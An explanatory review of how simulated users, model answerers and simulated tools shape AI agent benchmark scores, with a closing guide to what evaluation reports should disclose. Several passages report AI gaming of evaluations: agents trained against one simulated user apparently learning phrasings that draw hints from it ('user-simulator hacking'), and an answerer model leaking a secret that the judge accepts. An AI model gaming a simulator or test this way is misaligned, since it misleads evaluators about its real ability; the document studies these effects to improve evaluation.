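The lowest and highest results differ by nearly nine points, but each comes from three runs, and the runs varied by more than three points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 17 points. The cause is also uncertain. Sonnet 4.5 may have followed the customer's instruction better, but it is newer than τ-bench, so its training data may have included the tasks.

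A second swap test, in *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger spread. It used GPT-4.1 as the agent and six models as the customer. In the shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 49.1% when GPT-5-mini played the customer to 75.4% when GPT-5 did, a difference of 26 points for the same agent.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues attribute the spread in scores partly to the character traits in τ-bench's instructions, which the models playing the customer act out differently. When told that the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions such as "\*sobbing\*", while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. Removing the traits raised the agent's success rate in the shop tasks with all six customer models, and the average rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. But the scores still ranged from 50.9% to 77.2%, so the traits can't be the main reason for the spread.

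A swap test can show that a score depends on the simulated user, but researchers need results from people to learn which model gives the right score.

### The calibration gap in *Lost in Simulation*

To choose tasks for the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran the shop tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, for a total of 18. They removed names and character traits from the instructions. Each participant did four of the tasks, two harder and two easier, with GPT-4o as the agent.

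With participants from the United States, the agent's success rate was 45.2% and the calibration gap was 15.1 points. Results with people differed most from results with GPT-4o as the customer on two groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it never completed with GPT-4o, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it completed 60% of the time with GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look harder than they are and moderately difficult ones easier.

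Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the same five runs both sorted the tasks and supplied the simulated success rates. The published numbers confirm this. The paper gives an average gap of 25.9 points for the two levels together, which is the average of 30.8 − 0 = 30.8 and 60 − 39.0 = 21.0, so the simulated rates were exactly 0% and 60%, the values that defined the levels.

Regression to the mean is unavoidable here because the researchers picked the 0% tasks for having failed five times in a row, which can happen through bad luck. Some of those tasks would succeed in new runs, even with the same simulated customer. If every success rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely beforehand, a task that failed all five runs would succeed in about 14% of new runs, and a task that succeeded in all five would succeed in about 86%.

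Under this assumption, the simulated customer would show a calibration gap of about 8.6 points against its own future runs. If most tasks are either very easy or very hard, the gap falls to about 5 points. So even a simulated user that matched people perfectly would have produced perhaps a third to a half of the 15.1 points.

Regression to the mean explains some of the underestimate on the hardest tasks, but probably not all of it, because 30.8% is well above 14%. It doesn't explain the overestimate at the 60% level, where the expected rate in new runs is about 57%. But that level contains only three tasks with five simulated runs each, so the true simulated rate could be from about 37% to 77%, a range that just includes the 39.0% with people.

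A second set of simulated runs, used only for the comparison, would have removed the problem with little extra effort. Zhou, Sun and colleagues largely avoided it by defining a task's difficulty as its average success over all their simulated users, so one model's luck had little effect on the difficulty level.

Averaged over the six levels, the simulated success rate was 50.0%, only 4.8 points above the human rate, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. The simulated user therefore predicted the average success rate on this mix of tasks fairly well for US participants as a whole.

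### Differences between groups of speakers

The average includes two groups whose results differed by a large amount. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants in the United States who mostly used Standard American English and Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. They also recruited participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most of the groups they compared had about 40 people.

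| Participants | Success (%) | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50.0% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten percentage points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Regression to the mean can't explain this difference, because both groups were compared with the same simulated runs.

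The difference in success grew with age, from 8 points among participants under 35 to 12 points among those aged 35 to 54 and 19 points among those aged 55 and over. The 19-point figure is the least certain because the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 members. The differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

It is still unknown why the agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English. In both groups, messages averaged between 12 and 13 words, about a tenth contained a question and about a fifth contained a polite word. The agent took the right kind of action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of episodes with these speakers, compared with 25.2% in the other group. The agent may have misunderstood the dialect, or the participants may have conveyed the details differently. The groups differed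 in race as well as dialect, so the study can't separate their effects.

The researchers tried to narrow the gaps by changing the prompt for the simulated user. When they told the simulated user to use polite words sparingly, the gap narrowed by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but widened by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. When they gave it a local name and city, the gap narrowed by 7.9 points for India, widened by 8.6 points for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

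These changes may be mostly noise. After each change of prompt, the researchers sorted the tasks into difficulty levels again, using five new runs per task. With the politeness prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, which the researchers took as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But with so few runs, about 10 or 11 tasks would probably change level even if the test were repeated with the original prompt.

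### People playing a part

In both studies, participants were paid to play customers and given a paragraph describing what they wanted, such as a refund for an air purifier they had never bought. In one of the 18 tasks, the customer's card has $1,131 of credit left and the order costs more than $1,160. The participant has to ask about splitting the payment, then about cancelling the most expensive item, then about switching everything to the cheapest options, and finally about cancelling the whole order. A real customer would not have to memorise these requests and would not forget that the card had too little credit.

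Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulated users and 62.2% of those with people. They attribute the human errors to the ambiguity and misunderstandings that people naturally introduce. Some of those errors would surely occur in real customer service. Others, such as skipping a condition in the instructions, may occur only because the participant was following someone else's wishes.

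The human success rate in these studies is therefore not the rate a company would see with its customers. Real customers know what they want, but they may be angrier, more distracted, or quicker to give up than someone paid to finish. Role-play could make the success rate lower or higher than it would be in real use, and neither study can show which.

Nor can we compare the two human success rates, 63.6% and 45.2%, with each other:

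| | Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | All 165, airline and shop | 18 from the shop, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty |
| Character traits in the instructions | Kept | Removed |
| Participants | US adults from a general pool | US adults chosen by dialect and age |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

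The choice of tasks alone makes a large difference to the success rate. With GPT-4o as both agent and customer, the rate was 67.8% on all the shop tasks and 50.0% on the 18 selected tasks, because the researchers chose as many hard tasks as easy ones. The lower success rate with human customers in the second study therefore doesn't mean that its participants were worse at playing the customer.

### Models trained on real users

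Companies train assistant models to be helpful, clear and complete, which makes them poorly suited to imitating a customer who types three words. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, UserLM-8B, to play the user. They started with Llama-3-8B and trained it on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT to predict what the user would write next instead of what the assistant would reply. GPT-4o had written a short description of the user's aim for each conversation, so that evaluators could later give the model a task.

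By several measures, UserLM-8B resembled people much more than GPT-4o did. Software that detects AI-written text rated its opening messages 80% likely to be human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. It was also much better at ending a conversation where a real user had ended it. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant replied that it didn't know. GPT-4o often answered the question itself and stayed in the user's role in only 39% of cases, compared with 94% for UserLM-8B.

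Naous and colleagues then had the simulated users bring 65 mathematics and programming problems to an assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8B. They call the lower score a more realistic estimate, but they did not measure the assistant's score when people brought it the same problems, so we can't tell which of the two scores is closer to it.

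The τ-bench results give reason for doubt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues included UserLM-8B and three other specialised models, and the agent succeeded less often with all four than with people. They attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complicated role-play instructions, not to realism. UserLM-8B's index of 62.0 and its mistakes support this explanation. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent, and 10.6% of its messages expressed certainty, compared with 1.0% of people's. But these models are small, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers suggest that training on a separate collection of human conversations may still work. Such collections are appearing, including *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), which Google Research released for measuring how far simulated users differ from people.

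Training can also overcorrect ordinary habits such as conversation length. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real users took an average of 4.3 turns. A model prompted with a persona and a goal took 7.9, and one trained on conversations without further guidance took 3.6. A prompt that limited the length brought the average to 4.5 turns, but the simulated user's messages were shorter than people's, at 92 words instead of 113.

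### Profiles of real users

Researchers can instead keep a general model and give it a description of a particular person. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users simulated this way rank several agents as people do. The τ-bench studies can't show this because each tested only one agent with people.

Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents, then rated the assistant. They had GPT-4o play the same users and another model rate the resulting conversations. They grouped the conversations by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, which gave 27 groups for each kind of work, and measured how well the order of the groups' ratings matched. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated conversations ranked the groups in the same order as people did.

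With profiles that described the user's knowledge, preferences or writing style, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. These figures are rough because they come from only 27 groups. For mathematics, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.8 without profiles and about 0.5 to 0.9 with them.

The profiles also came from the same conversations the simulated users were meant to reproduce. A profile could record, for example, that the user was struggling with a concept, when the assistant's explanations may have caused the difficulty. An evaluator with a new agent has no such conversation and must use other people's profiles. Even a perfect profile would leave much unexplained, because people vary. In 34 cases, two participants worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, and in 35.3% of them only one reached the right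 answer.

For RealUserSim, Zhu, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o write 7,275 user profiles from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each profile consists of commands with examples. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and its examples are messages in which the real user did so. To test the profiles, the researchers had a simulated user repeat a real person's conversation, and GPT-4o judged whether the two matched in five respects. The match rate rose from 24.2% without a profile to 45.3% with one.

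The averages include technical knowledge, which matched in 93% of cases with or without a profile. The average for the other four respects (personality, style, way of giving information and pace) rose from about 7% without a profile to 33% with one, so two-thirds of the comparisons still failed.

In τ-bench, random profiles lowered GPT-4.1's success by an average of 3.2 points in the airline tasks and 3.5 in the shop tasks. Zhu, Tan and colleagues describe the profiles as a realistic stress test. These averages combine increases and decreases. With gpt-oss-20b as the customer, success rose by 7.3 points in the airline tasks and fell by 15.5 in the shop tasks. There were no results with people to show whether any of these changes made the scores more accurate. Three-quarters of the people whose age could be determined were under 25, and they had been talking to a chatbot, not contacting customer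 service.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) learns a numerical representation of users and can draw new users from it, whereas RealUserSim can only pick profiles of users already in its collection.

### A prompt that asks for human habits

The easiest approach is to tell the model how people behave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. With this prompt, the User-Sim Index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration gap grew from 18 to 29 points.

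| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The model became less polite and gave less of its information at the start, as intended. But it also became twice as uncertain as people, and it expressed less emotion than before, even though the prompt asked for frustration.

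The fall in the index makes the change in behaviour look larger than it is. Most of the fall comes from the measure of reactions to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1 and compares rare events by their ratio. When emotional messages fall from 1.3% to 0.7% of the total, a change of 0.6 percentage points, the score for emotion falls from 100 to 70. The larger calibration gap is more worrying, but it comes from one prompt, one model and 50 tasks, and other prompts may do better.

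### Acting like a person and conveying the task

In all these attempts, a simulated user that leaves out requirements, adds new ones or changes them, as people do, may give the agent a different task from the one the program scores. A τ-bench task has one correct final database, so the customer has to convey every requirement that leads to it.

RealUserSim's prompt gave the model a scenario, which was meant to determine what to say, and a profile, which was meant to determine how to say it. But the profile also changed the content. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel two bookings without affecting the other passengers. Without a profile, the model named both bookings. With a terse user's profile, it told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. In another task, the customer must insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling,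 but with a hesitant user's profile, the model agreed to cancel at the first attempt. Zhu, Tan and colleagues observe that "style often wins over task logic". Their prompt may have encouraged this by giving the profile the highest priority.

UserLM-8B has a similar problem. In the programming and mathematics problems, it conveyed about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. In 43.8% of its conversations, it also added demands that were not part of the task, such as a particular function name or a ban on a built-in command. Real users do this too, and a good assistant should comply. But if answers are still scored against the original task, an assistant can lose marks for doing what the user asked.

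A terse message can be a fair test if the agent could have asked what the customer meant. The agent that cancelled four bookings should probably have asked which ones "as listed" referred to, so that failure is evidence about the agent. The case where the customer agreed to cancel is evidence only about the simulated user, because no question from the agent would have revealed that the instruction said otherwise.

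An agenda like the one Schatzmann and colleagues described in 2007 can keep a simulated customer from omitting a requirement. Finding out which requirements a real customer would forget to mention requires conversations with people who had their own reasons for talking to the agent.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used such conversations to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions. They measured how well each one reproduced a ranking of agents based on real users' reactions, how closely its habits matched those of users in general, and how faithfully it kept to the goals, requirements and character of the person it played. SimulatorArena's simulated user came closest to the ranking, but the researchers' own profile-based one behaved more like real people, leading on the other two measures. The same judge model labelled both the real and the simulated reactions, so the rankings may agree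 partly because they share its errors.

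## What a score supports and what to report

A simulated user can put several agents in the right order and still give the wrong success rate for every one of them. Whether its scores are good enough therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude. The argument from a test score to a claim about another setting has three premises:

1. The agent succeeded in this environment.
2. The environment's replies match those in the intended setting, in the respects that affect success.
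3. The scoring matches the intended goal.

If all three are true, we can expect the agent to succeed in the intended setting too. The replies don't have to match in every way. The simulated customer can always be called Mei Davis without affecting a refund, but it matters if she gives her order number before the agent asks for it.

| Environment | Premise under most strain | Example |
|---|---|---|
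| Oracle function | The replies match the setting, once the claim goes beyond the game | A patient doesn't answer a doctor with two exact counts |
| Model answerer | The agent succeeded | GPT-4o-mini names the secret city, and the judge accepts the agent's repetition of it |
| Simulated user | The replies match the setting | A customer gives every detail in the first message |
| Simulated tool | The replies match the setting | A deleted file reappears |

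Any of the four can be scored badly. An agent that does nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because of the scoring code, and a perfect simulated customer would not have changed that.

### Four claims and what they need

An oracle function is best suited to testing the claim that an agent can solve a formal problem, such as the number-guessing game. The function's rules are the problem, so its replies match the setting unless the program has a bug. Luck is then the main thing to rule out. An agent that guessed 25 different numbers at random would find the secret in 0.5% of games, so even a modest score is good evidence of skill. In AR-Bench's detective cases, naming one of the five suspects at random would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4o scored 54% on these cases in 2025. If it always either worked out the murderer or guessed at random, it worked out only about 43% of the cases.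 A low score is weaker evidence that an agent can't solve the problem, since the agent may have lost games through formatting errors.

The claim that agent A is better than agent B requires less of the environment, because the environment's faults only have to affect both agents about equally. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on how its developers trained an open model, compares four agents on τ²-bench with three different models playing the customer. GLM-4.5-Air solved 57.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. All four agents scored highest with Sonnet 5 in every domain. The agents' ranking changed less than their scores. The ranking stayed the same in telecom, and the same agent led the shop tasks with all three customers, although by only 0.2 points with Sonnet 5.

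The same results undermine any claim that an agent will succeed with 80% of customers. GLM-4.5-Air reached that level with one simulated customer but fell far short with another, and the test doesn't show which score is closer to its success rate with real customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that agreement between several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model or prompt, but they still want any claim about real users to be checked with people.

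A claim about how well an agent will perform with customers also depends on what they ask for. If an agent handles 90% of simple requests and 50% of difficult ones, it will score 70% on a test with equal numbers of each. At a company where three-quarters of customer requests are simple, the same agent would handle 80% of all requests.

The claim that an agent is safe in deployment is the hardest to support because it concerns rare events. An agent that does nothing harmful in 300 independent episodes could still do harm in up to 1% of conversations (at 95% confidence), or 100 a day for a company with 10,000 daily conversations. The test also has to contain the conditions that lead to harm. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 agent tasks, made some tools fail temporarily, as real services do. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three runs hardly changed,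 but the share they solved all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. A test in which the tools always worked would not have shown this drop.

The scoring method matters just as much in tests of safety. Ye and colleagues wrote fixed rules for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised transaction, and had a program check them against the record of what each agent did. Across 14 agents, a language model that judged the same episodes from the transcript missed 37 of the 96 violations that the rules caught. In a smaller comparison, the judge missed 12 of 27 violations from the transcript, and it missed the same 12 when given the complete logs. People who reviewed those 12 without knowing which method had flagged them agreed with the rules every time.

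A harmful action in a test is much stronger evidence than its absence. If researchers can reproduce the action in a realistic system, they have shown that the agent is unsafe in that system, however artificial the original test was.

### Agents tested by their own family

A comparison between agents is invalid if the environment favours one of them, which could most obviously happen when a model from that agent's family plays the environment. In the swap test by Jiang and colleagues, four agents did slightly better when a model from their own developer played the environment, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

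Ye and colleagues tested the question more directly. In 38 of their tasks, the agent advises a simulated client who gives information only when asked, and one model both plays the client and judges the result. They ran three agents with three models as client and judge. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent passed in all three runs.

| Client and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
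|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 34.2 | 47.4 |

Ye and colleagues argue that a bias toward Claude would have made Claude's lead largest when Claude was also the client and judge. Its lead over the runner-up was 2.6 points with Claude in those roles, 5.3 with Gemini and 2.6 with GPT-5.4. This is a weak test, because 2.6 points is one task out of 38. When GPT-5.4 was the client and judge, it was also the runner-up, so its own score may have benefited from the same kind of bias.

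We can use all nine results in the table to compare pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. Each agent and each client appears once with its own family and twice with another, so differences in the agents' strength and the clients' difficulty cancel out. On average, agents passed 57.9% of tasks with their own family and 54.8% with another. The difference of 3.1 points is about one task and could easily be chance.

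A small average can hide a large effect on one comparison. The Gemini agent beat the GPT-5.4 agent by 5.3 points when Claude was the client and judge and by 2.6 when Gemini was, but lost by 13.2 when GPT-5.4 was. Because the researchers changed the client and judge together, we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 gave its own agent more helpful answers or more generous marks.

Other studies find own-family effects that differ from model to model. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing other people's emotions, used Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulators, and each model scored higher with itself as the simulator than with the other. Without those two models, the two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. In contrast, Seshadri and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* that their GPT-4o agent did worse with GPT-4o as the customer than with two of the three other models.

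A model's family can also matter when the model only scores the episodes or writes the tasks. *GAUGE* (2026) compared the marks that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave to the same agents. Claude gave higher marks overall, and the gap between the two judges was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the rest, on a seven-point scale. That could mean that Claude marks Claude agents too high or that GPT-5.5 marks them too low. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

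Language models wrote the tasks in *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), and agents scored only 0.5 points higher on average on tasks written by models from their own family. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, while MiniMax-M3 scored 19 points lower on its own family's tasks. Without its own family's tasks, GLM-5.1 drops from a clear second place to level with third.

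An evaluator therefore can't correct for family by subtracting a fixed number of points. It is safer to run every agent with models from at least two families and to show the ranking without own-family results.

### Agents trained with the simulator

Developers can also train an agent with the kind of simulated user later used to test it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks many times, and training makes the behavior that earned rewards more likely. If the same language model plays the user in every attempt, the agent may adapt to that model's typical responses as well as learn the task.

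Zeng, Lu and colleagues (*LOGIGEN*, 2026) looked for this by training two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user. They set the user's temperature to 0.1 for one copy, so that its wording hardly varied, and to 1.0 for the other. The copy trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards during training, and its scores on τ²-bench stayed high as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user. When GPT-4.1 played the user, that copy's score on the shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other copy's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first copy's.

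Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that the agent had found phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores fit that explanation but don't prove it. Testing it would require comparing the agent's conversations from before and after the peak.

A similar experiment had a less clear result. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained one small agent with gpt-oss-20b as the user and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outscored the other when tested with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes this pattern had disappeared, and both agents scored 44.1% with the larger model as the user. The experiment had 34 test tasks and only one training run per agent, so either result could be due to chance. The two user models also came from the same family,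 which may have made it easier for the agents to switch between them.

Training in a simulation can also produce skills that carry over. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) trained agents on episodes in which a language model simulated the environment. On two sets of tasks, they did about as well as agents trained on the same number of episodes from the real environment, and on τ²-bench they did better. These agents learned by imitating finished episodes instead of searching for whatever earned a reward, so they had less opportunity to discover a simulator's weaknesses.

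A more realistic simulator might also reduce the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a trained simulated user with a calibration gap of 6.9 points on τ-bench, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. It reports that agents trained with this simulator generalise better to unfamiliar user models. The paper argues that a simulator with a human style can still make tasks too easy or too hard, so that the agent learns from misleading successes and failures.

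Readers of a score need to know whether the agent trained with the same model that tested it. In the main results of *LOGIGEN*, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing. The agent scored 79.5%, close to the 80.0% listed for GPT-5, but GPT-5 was tested with GPT-4.1 as the user.

### What to report

An evaluation report should let readers check each premise. Every item in this list exposes an error that readers could not detect from the score alone.

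1. Who replies to the agent and who scores the episode. If one model does both, it can give away an answer and then accept it. A swap test will also be unable to separate the two effects, as with Ye and colleagues' clients.
2. The exact version of every model and of the benchmark, with the prompts, sampling settings, tools and limits. Raising the amount of reasoning allowed took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.3% to 55.9% in *Claw-Eval*, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed. Programs need the same care. Terminal-Bench (2025), which tests agents in isolated computer systems, found that an apparent top entry had changed the time limits. The report should also say whether the agent trained with the simulated user.
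3. What the environment knows. A model that has the solution can leak it, and one that lacks a fact may invent it. The description of the person matters as well. In the telecom tasks of Barres and colleagues, agents did better when the customer was a patient office administrator than when she was an anxious retired librarian. With no description at all, they did about as badly as with the librarian or worse, though each version of the customer had different tasks.
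4. Filters, retries and discarded episodes. Suppose an evaluator discards 10 of 100 episodes and the agent solves 54 of the remaining 90. The reported score is 60%, but the true one could be anywhere from 54% to 64%.
5. The number of runs per task and a confidence interval that treats tasks, not runs, as the independent cases. Without them, a lead of one task in 38 looks like a finding.
6. The error rate of the replies, from a check by people. Readers need to know how many replies the reviewers read, which agent had asked the questions, and whether the sample included failed episodes, since wrong answers can cause failures.
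7. A swap test with a model from another family. It shows how much of the score, and of the ranking, depends on the choice of model.
8. A comparison with people, and who they were. They have to take the right role. In AFFORDANCE 20Q, five people played 30% of the games as the questioner, and the best model was about 20 points behind them. That tells readers how hard the game is, but only people in the answerer's role can show whether the answers are realistic.
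9. The transcripts. Readers can then search for faults that the evaluators didn't think of, and rescore the episodes if the judge was wrong.

The report can be shorter when the environment is an oracle function. A swap test is unnecessary for a program that counts digits, for example, but the program's code and version should still be public.

### What evaluators disclose now

The τ²-bench paper covers much of the list. Barres and colleagues give the dated version of every model, the temperature (0), the number of runs (four) and the simulated customer's error rate, and they published the prompts, code and tasks. They also report the cost per task, about $0.09 for a GPT-4.1 agent and $0.06 for its customer. But all the scores come from one simulated customer, so readers can't tell how much they depend on that choice.

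The rules for submitting results to the τ²-bench leaderboard are stricter about consistency. Barres and colleagues require results for every task in all three domains, with the same agent, simulated customer and settings throughout. The submission must also include the full record of each episode. These rules apply only within an entry, so two entries can both follow them and still use different simulated customers. In practice, entries typically use the dated version of GPT-4.1 as the customer.

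Sierra complains in its *τ-Bench leaderboard* announcement that developers often publish results without the prompts, settings or computing budget. Sierra marks an entry as verified if it includes the transcripts and an independent check has confirmed the score. Verification shows that the agent got the score in this environment, but not that the simulated customer behaved like a real one. Visitors can read the recorded conversations to look for the simulated customer's mistakes.

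Outside the leaderboard, reports often omit the details when they repeat scores from other reports. *LOGIGEN* lists τ²-bench results for 28 models besides its own. For ten of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, the column for the simulated user is blank, though the developers may have named the user elsewhere. The other 18 were tested with four different simulated users, and Gemini 3 Pro was tested with itself as the user. Given the swing of nearly 24 points in *Rufus-Air*, readers should not treat such a table as a ranking. *Rufus-Air* names the simulated user, the judge, the number of runs and the temperature, and warns readers to match the user before comparing papers.

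Both 2026 studies with human customers recommend more than this. *Lost in Simulation* calls for results with several user models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends reporting the simulated user's behaviour, the agent's success and the users' ratings separately. It also advises developers who use human conversations to improve a simulator to test it on different conversations.

### The cost of full reporting

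Most of the nine items take almost no time or money to report, because the models, prompts, settings and transcripts are already on the evaluator's computer. The swap test, the check of replies and the comparison with people take more, so a small team may reasonably object that it can't report all nine items for every test.

A swap test costs roughly as much as the original test. One run of all 279 τ²-bench tasks cost Barres and colleagues about $40, so four runs would cost about $160. Repeating them with another customer at a similar price would bring the total to about $320.

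People cost more than simulators, but they don't have to repeat every task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators and then giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. The evaluator then reports whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. In *Lost in Simulation*, a conversation was expected to take just under ten minutes. At that pace, having three people do each of the 279 tasks would take about 131 hours, while 30 tasks would take about 14. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that is about $2,000 for all 279 tasks or $210 for 30, plus recruitment.

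With the smaller set of 90 conversations, the success rate has a margin of error of about ten points either way. That is enough to detect a simulated customer that inflates the score by 14 points, but not one that inflates it by five. Comparing two agents also takes twice as many conversations. How much to spend should depend on the claim. A simulator is enough for a developer choosing between two prompts, but a company that promises 80% success with customers should pay for the human check.

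Future models may train on published transcripts and learn the answers. Evaluators can keep some tasks private and publish the rest.

### An example report

Suppose a test gives an agent 40 faults in a home heating system, each with 12 possible causes. In the circuit task, the agent opens valves and reads sensors, and a program computes the readings. In the phone task, the agent questions the householder, played by a language model. All names and figures in this report are made up.

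| | Circuit task | Phone task |
|---|---|---|
| What replies | Program, version 1.3 | Model P, version of 1 September 2026, temperature 1, published prompt |
| What scores | Program compares the cause the agent names with the true one | The same program |
| Agent | Agent X, version of 10 October 2026, temperature 0.7, 20 actions | The same agent, 20 questions |
| Trained with this environment | No | No |
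| What the environment knows | The complete state of the heating system | What the householder can see and hear, but not the cause |
| Filters and discarded episodes | An unreadable action costs one turn; none discarded | Replies over 40 words get up to three retries; 4 of 200 episodes stopped and count as failures |
| Runs | 5 per fault | 5 per fault |
| Success (95% interval) | 85% (78% to 92%) | 70% (60% to 80%) |
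| Checked replies | An engineer recalculated 50 readings and found no errors | Two people read 300 replies from solved and failed episodes; 9 were wrong (3%) |
| Swap test | None | 76% with Model Q, from another company |
| Agent Y, for comparison | 83% | 58% with Model P, 64% with Model Q |
| People as the householder | None | 36 UK adults, recruited online and playing a part, on 12 of the faults: 56%, against 68% with Model P on the same faults |
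| Transcripts | All public | Public for 35 faults, private for 5 |

The circuit results support the claim that Agent X can find faults in this simulated system, since guessing would succeed only 8% of the time. They don't show that it is better at this than Agent Y, which was two points behind. In the phone task, Agent X led by 12 points with both simulated householders, which is good evidence that it questions them better.

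The report doesn't support a claim that Agent X would succeed with 70% of real householders. The agent did 13 points worse with people than with Model P, and with only 36 human conversations, its true performance with people could be anywhere from about 7 points better to 33 points worse. The report also doesn't show that the agent is safe to put on a helpline, because the 40 faults don't include a gas leak or any other fault where wrong advice would be dangerous.
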